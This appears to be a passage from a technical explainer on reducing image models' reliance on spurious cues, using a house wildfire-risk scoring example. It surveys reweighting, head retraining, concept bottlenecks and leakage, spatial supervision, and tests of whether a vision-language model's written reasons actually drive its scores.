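### Just Train Twice

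A model that follows the branches makes most of its mistakes on conflicting cases, so its mistakes can help to locate them. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, train a first model briefly, before it can memorise the exceptions, and collect the training pictures it gets wrong in an error set $E$. They then train a second model to minimise

$$\lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i),$$

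which amounts to repeating each picture in the error set $\lambda$ times. If the first model followed the branch rule exactly, $E$ would contain the 180 conflicting houses. Repeating them ten times would reduce the rule's match with the labels from 94% to 61%.

Real error sets can also include many images in which the shortcut gives the right answer. On Waterbirds, the error set contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19% of it. The published figures imply that just over half of the set was waterbirds on water, where bird and background agree. Liu and colleagues think these were included because waterbirds are the rarer class. Removing them from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every picture in the error set with another from the same group made almost no difference, so the mix of groups mattered more than the individual pictures.

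The error set will also include houses that the expert graded wrongly, and the second model will then train on each wrong label ten times. If a tired expert sometimes graded by the trees, those wrong labels agree with the branch rule, so they will not enter the error set.

The method needs the cue marked on the validation pictures, to choose $\lambda$ and the length of the first training run, but not on the training pictures. When Liu and colleagues chose these settings by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 62.5%. With 119 validation pictures it was 86.9%, but with half as many it dropped to 76.0%.

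The figure of 119 is likely too low for the house set. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that researchers tune these methods on validation sets with a high share of the rare groups. A random sample of 119 houses would contain about seven conflicting cases, and only two or three dangerous houses without a branch.

### Retraining only the head

A network that relies on the background can still have learned to recognise the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues took the network with 73.8% worst-group accuracy and tested it on the same birds with the backgrounds replaced by plain grey. It reached 93.7%, almost as high as a network trained on grey backgrounds from the start. The encoder had evidently learned features that represent the birds well, but the head gave the background too much weight.

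Their method, deep feature reweighting, corrects only the head:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on all the labelled pictures.
2. Discard the head and keep the encoder as it is.
3. Take labelled pictures that the network has not trained on, and draw the same number from each group.
4. Train a new head on these, with a penalty that sets the weights of unhelpful encoder outputs to zero.
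5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random draws, and average the ten heads.

On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% and lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2%. Only the pictures in step 3 need the cue marked.

It is important not to retrain the encoder. Retraining every layer on the small balanced set gave a worst-group accuracy of only 35.6% on Waterbirds. The set was too small for learning visual features, but large enough for the head to learn which of the encoder's outputs to use. Step 3 also works better with pictures the encoder was not trained on. On the celebrity portraits, a head retrained on held-out pictures reached 88.3%, compared with 80.7% for one retrained on the encoder's own training pictures. The encoder has probably fitted its training pictures so closely that its outputs for them are cleaner than those for new pictures.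 Nguyen avoids this problem by splitting the training data in advance, with one part for the encoder and the other for the head.

Many developers never fine-tune the encoder. With an encoder trained only on ImageNet, the balanced head still reached 88.7% on Waterbirds but only 73.1% on the portraits, perhaps because telling birds apart is closer to the task the encoder was trained on.

Retraining the head on a few dozen images per group can make results worse. In Ahsan and colleagues' tests, it did so with 25 labelled images per group but helped with 200. A balanced draw from the house set has 60 per group, and the encoder may output more numbers than there are houses in the draw. The developer should check the new head on conflicting cases not used in step 3, which would have to come from the same 60 houses or from new labels.

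### How the methods compare

Kirichenko and colleagues compared these methods on the two standard image sets. Their figures for Just Train Twice and group DRO are the same as those Liu and colleagues had published.

| Method | Where someone must mark the cue | Waterbirds: worst group / average | Portraits: worst group / average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nowhere | 74.9% / 98.1% | 46.9% / 95.3% |
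| Just Train Twice | Validation pictures | 86.7% / 93.3% | 81.1% / 88.0% |
| Subsampling | Training and validation pictures | 89.1% / not given | 85.6% / not given |
| Group DRO | Training and validation pictures | 91.4% / 93.5% | 88.9% / 92.9% |
| Retraining the head | Validation pictures | 92.9% / 94.2% | 88.3% / 91.3% |

All four methods help a great deal here, and the best three differ only slightly. But in all of these experiments, someone had marked the right cue, at least on the validation images.

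In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested methods on examples that had not been labelled for the cue. They trained more than 10,000 models to compare 20 methods on 12 sets of images and text, with the same amount of tuning for each method. Without labels for the cue, a method such as group DRO can only use the classes as groups. Averaged over the 12 sets, worst-group accuracy was 59.9% for ordinary training, 60.1% for Just Train Twice, 64.5% for group DRO and 66.2% for retraining the head. On Waterbirds, group DRO reached only 73.1%, while retraining the head still reached 89.0%.

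MetaShift, a set of cat and dog pictures with 2,276 training images, is the closest in size to the house set. Ordinary training reached 82.1% on it, and the best method added only three points. The smallest group in MetaShift is 8.6% of the data, much larger than the 2% of houses that are dangerous and have no nearby branch.

The researchers also balanced the training data for the encoder and the head separately. On sets where a spurious correlation was the main problem, balancing the head's data added 8.1 points on average, while balancing the encoder's data made no real difference. Neither helped when the test pictures had a property that was missing from the training set. If an insurer expands into a region of adobe houses and has no labelled pictures of them, reweighting its existing pictures is unlikely to help.

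When nobody has marked the cue, Yang and colleagues recommend choosing the model with the best accuracy on its worst class. On six of the sets, models chosen this way had a worst-group accuracy 1.8 points below that of the best possible choice, compared with 15.0 points below for models chosen by overall accuracy. The rule works when the conflicting cases are concentrated in one class, as with blond men among the blond portraits.

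It would not work for the house set, where the conflicting cases are spread over two classes of similar size. The branch rule is right on 95.9% of the high-risk houses and 92.2% of the low-risk ones, so its worst-class accuracy is slightly above the 92% of the model that uses roofs and decks.

Yang and colleagues found that better worst-group accuracy tended to go with lower precision on the worst class, meaning that a smaller share of the model's positive answers were right. Of the 1,470 houses without a nearby branch, 60 are dangerous. A model like the one in the earlier two-by-two table would find 20 of the dangerous houses and wrongly flag 30 safe ones, so 40% of its warnings would be right. After rebalancing, it might be 90% accurate on both the dangerous and the safe houses. It would then find 54 dangerous houses but wrongly flag 141 safe ones, and only 28% of its warnings would be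 right. An insurer might accept that if it sends an inspector to each flagged house, but should not if it cancels policies automatically.

A different encoder may also help. Yang and colleagues report consistent gains in worst-group accuracy with encoders pretrained on larger and more varied image collections. This partly answers the earlier question of whether a stronger encoder reduces the problem, but their 2023 study did not include encoders made for aerial photographs.

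### Fixing one shortcut can strengthen another

Images of houses contain more than one misleading cue, and most of these methods were tested on data with only one. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues built a dataset with two, called UrbanCars. Each picture shows a city car or a country car pasted onto a city or country background, with another object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background matches the type of car in 95% of the training pictures, the object also matches in 95%, and neither matches in only 0.25%.

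The researchers measured how many percentage points accuracy fell when the background, the object or both did not match the car. A plus sign means accuracy rose.

| Training method and the cues marked | Overall accuracy | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Subsampling, background only | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
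| Subsampling, object only | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Group DRO, background only | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Retraining the head, object only | 97.4% | −19.1 | −8.6 | −64.9 |
| Group DRO, both cues | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Subsampling, both cues | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

Each method reduced reliance on the cue that it balanced and increased reliance on the other. Subsampling by object nearly quadrupled the loss from an unusual background. Once the object no longer predicts the car, the background is the easiest cue left, and it still matches the car 95% of the time. Retraining the head had the mildest side effect but also reduced reliance on the marked cue the least.

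Correcting one cue was still better than correcting none on pictures where both were unusual. Accuracy on these pictures was about 28% with ordinary training and 57% after subsampling by background.

Balancing both cues removes the side effect but needs far more data. If city and country cars are equally common, the smallest of the eight groups contains about one picture in 800, so subsampling keeps only 1% of the training set, which explains the fall to 71.1%. In the house set, if branches contradict the label in 6% of houses and solar panels independently do so in 5%, both contradict it in about nine houses out of 3,000. Targeted labelling is the only practical way to get more such houses.

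Just Train Twice had the same problem without any marks. After one pass through the data, the first model relied mostly on the background, so using its mistakes reduced reliance on the background but slightly increased reliance on the object. After two passes, the first model also relied on the object, and the effect reversed. A developer who doesn't know the cues can't tell which ones the error set reflects.

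Li and colleagues found similar trade-offs in ImageNet, where many pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark. Adding a watermark to the test pictures cut a standard network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Training on repainted pictures made the network a little less dependent on texture but slightly more dependent on the watermark to recognise cartons. The evidence for the increased dependence on the watermark is weak, because the change amounts to three of the 50 carton pictures in the test set.

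Last layer ensemble, a method for reducing reliance on shortcuts, trains several heads on one encoder. Each head learns from pictures with one kind of edit, such as swapped backgrounds, and one more learns from the originals. A small classifier estimates which kind of change a new picture shows and weights the heads accordingly. On UrbanCars, the method kept overall accuracy at 96.7% and lost only 5.9 points when both shortcut cues were unusual. Nobody has to mark the cues on individual pictures, but the developer has to know what they are and be able to edit each one. The test pictures were composites made in the same way as the training pictures, so the method may perform worse on real photographs.

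### What carries over to numerical scores

All these experiments sorted pictures into classes, so none of them shows how well the methods work for a score from 0 to 3. The weights are the easiest part to transfer, because a developer can multiply each house's squared error by a weight $w_i$ and fit the head as usual. To remove the link between the cue and the grade, the developer sorts the houses by distance band $b$ and grade $k$, and sets

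$$w_{bk} = \frac{p(b)\,p(k)}{p(b,k)},$$

where $p$ is the share of houses in a band, in a grade, or in both at once. With the two bands and two grades used so far, the weights are 12.0 for dangerous houses without a branch, 6.5 for safe houses with one, and 0.53 for the rest.

Unequal weights reduce the amount of information in the set. A common measure of what is left is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx 620,$$

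so the 3,000 weighted houses are worth about 620 equally weighted ones, still more than the 240 that subsampling keeps. Finer scores make this harder. Four grades and three distance bands give 12 combinations, and there may be no house at all with the best grade and a branch over the roof. No weight can make up for an empty combination, so the developer has to find such houses or merge some of the bands.

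Group DRO needs more care when the labels are scores. A group can have a large squared error simply because experts disagree about its houses, and the method would then keep giving extra weight to a group that no model could score accurately. If the expert grades some houses twice, the developer can use the spread between the two grades to estimate the unavoidable error and subtract it from the group's loss.

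Just Train Twice collects the examples that a first model gets wrong, but when the output is a number, answers aren't simply right or wrong. Collecting the examples with the largest errors is a poor substitute, because imperfect models pull their scores towards the middle and so make large errors on the best and worst houses, whatever the trees look like. Comparing each error with the average error for houses of the same grade would correct for this.

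Retraining the head is the method that transfers most directly to image-based scoring models. The new head is a linear regression on the encoder's outputs that weights each training example and penalises large coefficients. It takes seconds to fit.

Removing the link completely goes too far for a real hazard such as trees. A more sensible target is the strength of link that the developer expects where the insurer will use the model. For the county where the branch rule matches 70% of the expert's grades, the developer would count each conflicting house 5 times and each agreeing house about 0.74 times.

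## Making the model use the features experts name

Reweighting makes a shortcut less useful in training, but the model can still base its score on anything in the photograph. A stricter approach splits the scoring into two stages. The model first measures features that the expert has named, and then a formula short enough for the expert to read combines the measurements into a score.

On the story's scale, where 3 is the safest, an invented formula might be

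$$s = 3 - 0.9\,(\text{fuel within five feet}) - 0.7\,(\text{wooden deck}) - 0.8\,(\text{wooden roof}) - 0.4\,(\text{branch within 35 feet}),$$

where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if not. A treeless plot with firewood against the wall and a wooden deck scores 1.4, however far away the nearest branch is. Replacing the deck with stone raises the score to 2.1. The expert can dispute any of the four weights, forbid weights with the wrong sign, or cap the weight on branches. Sometimes the formula already exists. The assessors in Grand County had a fixed number of points for each attribute, so a developer there would only need to train the first stage.

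The expert can also delete misleading features. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, describes a method that expresses the model's decision rule as a logical formula, so that an expert can remove features such as rulers, dense hair or dark corners. This works only for cues that appear in the formula.

### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned ordinary image networks into two-stage models. Their "concepts" are the features an expert names. One network, $g$, predicts the concepts from the image $x$, and another, $f$, predicts the label from those concepts alone, so that the output is $f(g(x))$. They trained the two parts in three ways:

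- **Independent:** $f$ learns from the true concepts, as people recorded them.
- **Sequential:** $g$ learns first, and $f$ then learns from its predictions.
- **Joint:** both learn together, minimising the error on the label plus $\lambda$ times the error on the concepts.

One of Koh and colleagues' tasks, grading knee X-rays for arthritis, resembles house scoring. Radiologists had graded 36,369 X-rays from 0 to 3 and recorded ten features of each, such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint. The other task was to identify 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, such as wing colour. Koh and colleagues also pasted birds of each species onto their own type of background for training, then changed the pairings for testing.

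| Model | Knee X-rays: typical error, in grades | Birds: wrong species | Birds with changed backgrounds: wrong species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight from image to label | 0.441 | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 48.2% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 48.2% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, where radiologists use the same ten features to decide the grade, but it did reduce accuracy on the birds. When the backgrounds changed, the bottleneck models made fewer mistakes than the ordinary model, though they still got almost half the birds wrong.

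Koh and colleagues explain that many species share an attribute such as black wings, so it appears against many backgrounds and no single background predicts it. This protection is weaker for houses if most wooden decks stand under trees, because a deck detector could learn to respond to the trees. The first stage would then contain the shortcut. The developer therefore has to test each detector on its own conflicting cases, such as decks in open yards.

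The choice between independent and sequential training also affects the tree shortcut. In the earlier regression example, the expert graded only on combustible material, but the regression gave tree distance a weight of 0.42 because its reading of that material was noisy. Sequential training would reproduce that weight because $f$ learns from the noisy readings. Independent training would give tree distance a weight of zero, because $f$ learns from the expert's own record of the material, but the error on ordinary photographs would be somewhat larger.

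Someone has to label the features, but only in the training pictures. On the X-rays, a sequential model trained on about a quarter of the data performed as well as the ordinary model trained on all of it. If the same were true for houses, the bottleneck would save the expert time as long as scoring a photograph and recording its features took less than four times as long as scoring it alone. There was no comparable saving on the birds, and a quarter of the X-rays is still about 9,000 pictures.

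People can correct the features the model predicts. Replacing two predicted features with the radiologists' values cut the typical error on the X-rays from more than 0.4 grades to about 0.3. A homeowner who proves that the "wooden deck" is stone could likewise have the score recalculated.

### Leakage

A measured feature can contain information that its name doesn't describe. Suppose the first stage gives each house a probability of having a wooden deck. Houses with a deck get 0.99 if a branch is near and 0.80 if not, while houses without a deck get 0.20 if a branch is near and 0.01 if not. With a cut-off at 0.5, the detector is right about every deck. But the second stage receives the full number, which also reveals whether a branch is near. Researchers call this leakage. Training the two stages together encourages it, because the extra information reduces the error on the label.

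Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage with mutual information, $I$, the amount that one variable reveals about another. For feature $i$, with true value $c_i$ and predicted value $\hat c_i$, their score is

$$\text{leakage}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right),$$

where $H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about the label. In a county where half the houses are high-risk, a true deck record that matches the risk label for 70% of houses contains 0.12 bits of information about it. If the model's deck number can predict the label for 90% of houses, it contains at least 0.53 bits. The leakage is then at least 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1.

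Accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of simple shapes, and both predicted every feature and label correctly. When the predicted features were replaced with the true ones, one model's accuracy didn't change, but the other's fell to 67 percentage points below that of a second stage trained on the true features. The faulty model had been trained with a much smaller weight, $\lambda$, on predicting the features. Increasing $\lambda$ reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and very large values made the models worse at predicting the label.

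The surest remedy is to round each feature to yes or no and train the two stages independently. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls this an ad hoc restriction, but it suits a house score because it prevents the second stage from learning a hidden code. Rounding still doesn't correct a deck detector that responds to trees.

A developer can also look for accuracy that the named features can't explain. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the model's accuracy minus the best accuracy possible with the true features. If the expert's records predict 88% of the grades at best and the model reaches 93%, the other five percentage points came from something else. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) starts with the features least related to the label and compares how well their true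 and predicted values predict the label. A narrow driveway counts for only 10 of the 1,000 points in Grand County, so a driveway measurement that predicts the grade well must contain information besides the width.

Some researchers defend leakage, as the title of *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) indicates. A leak can supply information that the list of features lacks. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsy features, although the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If the model's number for tumour grade also encodes signs of spread, its recommendations may improve. But a doctor who corrects the grade will then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade. A homeowner who corrects the record of a deck would have the same problem.

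Some developers instead add unnamed features to the bottleneck, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025). These features hold the extra information separately from the named ones, but the expert can't inspect it.

### Features from vision-language models

A vision-language model, trained on pictures and text together, can supply the features without an expert labelling each photograph. The developer writes phrases such as "a wooden deck attached to a house", and the model measures how well each photograph matches each phrase. A simple second stage then learns to combine these measurements. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) cites several similar methods, including label-free concept bottleneck models and VLG-CBM.

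These methods reduce the work of labelling but make it less certain what each feature measures. A match with "wooden deck" may also depend on garden furniture or trees, which often appear in pictures of decks. The match is also a continuous number, so it can leak information beyond the named feature. To check for these problems in a set of 3,000 houses, the expert could record the features of a few hundred, including some with decks in open yards and some with trees but no deck, and compare them with the model's values.

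Older evidence suggests that naming a feature after an expert concept does little to guarantee that the model detects that concept. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn* (2021) used heatmaps to examine models trained on expert concepts and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the images. Heatmaps are weak evidence, but the finding is a reason to test features by editing photographs.

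### Teaching the model where to look

Instead of naming features, the expert can mark where the relevant evidence is. One method penalises the model in training for responding to pixels outside that region. With $s_i$ for the score of photograph $i$ and $x_{ip}$ for its pixel $p$, the model minimises

$$\sum_i \ell(y_i, s_i) + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{p\ \text{outside}} \left(\frac{\partial s_i}{\partial x_{ip}}\right)^2.$$

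The first term is the ordinary error. The second grows when a slight change to a pixel outside the relevant area would change the score. This penalty could reduce a model's reliance on the neighbour's shed or the tint of the road. It would not reduce reliance on solar panels, because they are on the roof, which the expert would certainly mark as relevant. Branches near the house are also relevant, so the penalty would not affect the branch rule.

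Developers can also train the model to predict where the abnormality is. Saab, Hooper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Reliance on Spurious Features in Medical Image Classification with Spatial Specificity*, trained models on three kinds of label: a yes or no for the whole image, a box around the abnormality, or its exact outline. Their chest X-rays had the familiar link between a collapsed lung and a chest drain. They measured AUC on all the test images and on those that showed a collapsed lung or a drain but not both. In their skin images, they planted seven correlations with features such as rulers and ink marks, then reversed these correlations in the test set.

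| Training labels | X-rays: all cases | X-rays: conflicting cases | Skin images: correlations reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 0.909 | 0.455 | 0.359 |
| Yes or no, with Just Train Twice | 0.926 | 0.559 | 0.444 |
| Boxes | 0.924 | 0.720 | 0.305 |
| Outlines | 0.933 | 0.820 | 0.727 |

The overall AUC hardly changed, but on conflicting X-rays, training on outlines improved the models from slightly worse than guessing to fairly good. The models trained on boxes and outlines also used a different network from the yes-or-no models and more varied versions of each picture, which may explain part of the gain. The skin images give a cleaner comparison because the box and outline models used the same network, and only the outlines helped. Saab and colleagues suspect that the boxes included too much of the surrounding skin, along with the misleading cues.

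The method also worked with small labelled sets. With 600 training images, about half of them showing a collapsed lung, the AUC on conflicting cases was 0.656 with outlines and 0.654 with boxes. Both were about 20 points above the yes-or-no model in the table. Outlines clearly outperformed boxes only with more data. A technique that made the network's representations of abnormal pixels more similar to one another raised the 600-image result to 0.697.

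Saab and colleagues estimate that an outline takes about 45 clicks, compared with two for a box. At a second per click, 300 outlines take less than four hours, which a small wildfire project could manage. The total would be higher, though, because the expert would have to outline several things in each photograph.

The remaining errors were worst where the cue overlapped the region of interest. On the skin images, the outline model depended most on hair, gel bubbles and rulers, which often lie across the lesion, and least on dark corners, which rarely touch it. In the X-rays, the tip of a drain can lie inside the collapsed area. Locating the evidence precisely therefore can't separate it from a cue in the same pixels.

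For houses, outlines are more useful for measuring than for guiding where the model looks. If a network outlines the walls, the deck and the tree crowns, ordinary software can calculate the distance in metres from the nearest branch to the wall. That distance becomes one named input, and the expert sets its weight. Classifiers trained on objects cut out of their surroundings did poorly in the earlier experiment, but here the network still receives the whole photograph, both in training and in use.

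### Copying a better attention map

Drawing regions by hand may be unnecessary if a model can borrow them from classes it knows well. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition*, tried this on image collections with a few common classes and many rare ones. They use class activation maps, heatmaps that show which areas support a given class. For a rare-class photograph, such as a speedboat, their method works as follows:

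1. It finds the common classes that the network considers most likely for the photograph, and makes a map for each.
2. It averages the maps, giving more weight to those that are smooth and concentrated in one area.
3. It trains the network to make its "speedboat" map resemble that average.

On a version of ImageNet with rare classes, this improved accuracy on the rarest classes by 1.4 to 3.8 points for networks trained from scratch. In one set of tests, weighting the maps by both smoothness and concentration gave 55.95% overall accuracy, compared with 54.68% without the method. Weighting them by only one of the two lowered accuracy to 53.6–54.0%.

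Wan and colleagues measured accuracy on rare classes and how closely the maps matched those of a network trained on balanced data. Neither measure directly tests how the network handles conflicting cases. The method also assumes that a smooth, compact map is less likely to show a shortcut. A tree crown beside a house is also smooth and compact, so the method could treat a map of the branch rule as a good example to copy.

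### Giving a general model the expert's rules

A developer with very few labels might skip training and ask a general vision-language model to score images using the expert's written rules. The AI in the actuary's story worked this way, but it had no weights for the rules and based its score on the nearest branch. A better prompt would include the weights, or ask only for the features so that a formula could compute the score.

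The closest published evidence is about whole regions. In *FireScope*, Markov, Ailuro and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, without further training, to rate the wildfire risk of areas of about 100 square kilometres from 0 to 9. Its agreement with an official American risk map was 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A much smaller model that they trained for the task reached 0.77. This doesn't show how much written rules would help with a single house, and newer general models may do better, but it is a reason to test a general model against expert grades before relying on it.

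### FireScope

Markov and colleagues built a two-part system. The first part is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model. It receives a satellite image and 60 climate figures for the area, writes out its reasoning and gives a score from 0 to 9. They trained it by reinforcement learning, with full reward for the right score, partial reward for a near miss and a small reward for the right format. They did not reward the reasoning. The second part is a smaller image network, which uses the satellite image and the score to draw a detailed risk map. Most experiments used only 1,000 training areas, all in the United States.

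They tested the maps on real fires, using AUC to measure how well the predicted risk separated burned areas from areas without a fire. The ranges cover three map-drawing networks.

| What the map-drawing network received | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite image only | 0.749–0.782 | 0.679–0.705 |
| Image and climate figures | 0.728–0.778 | 0.557–0.689 |
| Image and a score given without written reasoning | 0.730–0.782 | 0.696–0.713 |
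| Image and a score given after written reasoning | 0.758–0.766 | 0.717–0.750 |

Adding the reasoning model's score left the average American result about the same and raised the European one by about four points. Markov and colleagues suggest that written reasoning makes a model rely on features that cause fires instead of on spurious correlations with local appearance.

Their results do show a shortcut, though it comes from the climate figures. A small network that received only those figures, and no image, agreed with the American risk map as well as the reasoning model did, at 0.77. In Europe, the small network's AUC fell to 0.524, close to guessing, while the reasoning model's was 0.748. Markov and colleagues think that models can memorise the climate of each American region along with its risk. Because this cue-only baseline matched the reasoning model in the United States, good agreement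 there is no evidence that a model reasons about vegetation or terrain.

The evidence that the written reasoning caused the improvement is weaker. The same language model reached 0.701 in Europe without reasoning, but that version also lacked the partial rewards and the extra weight for rare scores, because it was trained by ordinary supervised learning. In another test, the researchers attached a map-drawing component directly to Qwen, which produced the map in one pass with no written reasons. It reached 0.738 in Europe, higher than two of the three FireScope versions, so much of the gain may come from using a large pretrained model. Training the version without reasoning on the same rewards would help to settle the question.

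With forty times more training data, an image-only network reached 0.699 in Europe, still below the 0.750 reached by the same type of network with the reasoning model's score.

FireScope's satellite images have pixels 10 metres wide, so a house covers only a few of them and a deck is too small to see. The results provide little evidence about whether reasoning would stop a house-scoring model from basing its scores on the nearest branch.

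### Whether the stated reasons drive the score

A model can write "wooden deck against the wall" and still base its score on the trees. Markov and colleagues tested how much the explanation affects the score by having another language model rewrite each explanation to argue for the opposite level of risk without changing the facts. This moved the predicted risk a third of the way towards the opposite end of the scale, while rewording an explanation without changing its meaning moved it only about 9% of the possible distance. The text therefore has some influence on the score, but the explanation may leave out much of what determines it.

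Two wildfire experts also read summaries of the reasoning for 50 areas, without the conclusions, and guessed the risk. Their agreement with the true levels was 0.33 and 0.11. When the explanations came from GPT-5, which had been told the right answer, it was 0.50 and 0.59. With only 50 areas, an agreement of 0.11 could easily be due to chance.

None of these tests shows whether the reasons came from the picture. For a house-scoring model, a developer could change the photograph and the text separately:

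- Replace the deck with stone in the photograph. The model should stop mentioning a wooden deck, and its score should rise about as much as the expert's.
- Leave the photograph alone and change "wooden deck" to "stone patio" in the explanation, then ask for the score again. If the score stays the same, the model isn't using that statement.
- Move the tree in the photograph. If the score jumps while the explanation still talks only about the deck, the explanation is hiding a shortcut.

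A developer can also guarantee that the stated reasons determine the score by calculating it from the stated features alone, with a program that never receives the photograph. The model should state those features by answering a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, because free text such as "a heavily wooded plot" could still reveal the trees. The result is a concept bottleneck with a vision-language model as its first stage. The expert then only has to check whether the answers are true.

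### What the expert's list leaves out

The main argument for training straight from image to score is that experts don't know everything. In the bird experiment, the ordinary network made fewer mistakes than any of the bottleneck models when the backgrounds stayed the same, so the photographs probably contained useful information that the bottlenecks lost. The Grand County fire showed that experts' wildfire scores also leave room for improvement. A network trained on which houses burned might learn to detect a dangerous arrangement of sheds and fences that nobody had thought to put on the form.

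This argument applies only to models trained on outcomes. If the label is the expert's own grade, anything that predicts the grade but is not among the expert's reasons is at best a stand-in for one of those reasons. Outcome labels are also scarce. The 23 burned homes in Grand County are far too few for a network to tell a subtle hazard from a coincidence of that one fire. The ordinary bird network's advantage also disappeared when the backgrounds changed, which suggests that some of its extra information was a shortcut.

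A developer doesn't have to choose one approach entirely. The score can combine the expert's features with a limited correction from an image network:

$$s = b + \sum_j w_j c_j + r(x), \qquad |r(x)| \le 0.3.$$

Here the $c_j$ are the named features, $b$ and the $w_j$ come from the expert or from independent training, and $r(x)$ is the network's correction. The correction can't move the score by more than 0.3 points, whatever cue the network has learned. Koh and colleagues warn that such a side channel makes it harder to correct one feature cleanly, because the network may already have accounted for that feature, but the limit on $r(x)$ keeps this problem small.

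The houses with the largest corrections are then worth showing to the expert. If they share something that could plausibly spread fire, such as a fence running from one house to the next, the developer can test whether it also predicts losses in fires that the network was not trained on. If it does, it becomes another named feature. If the houses share only solar panels, the developer can set the correction to zero.
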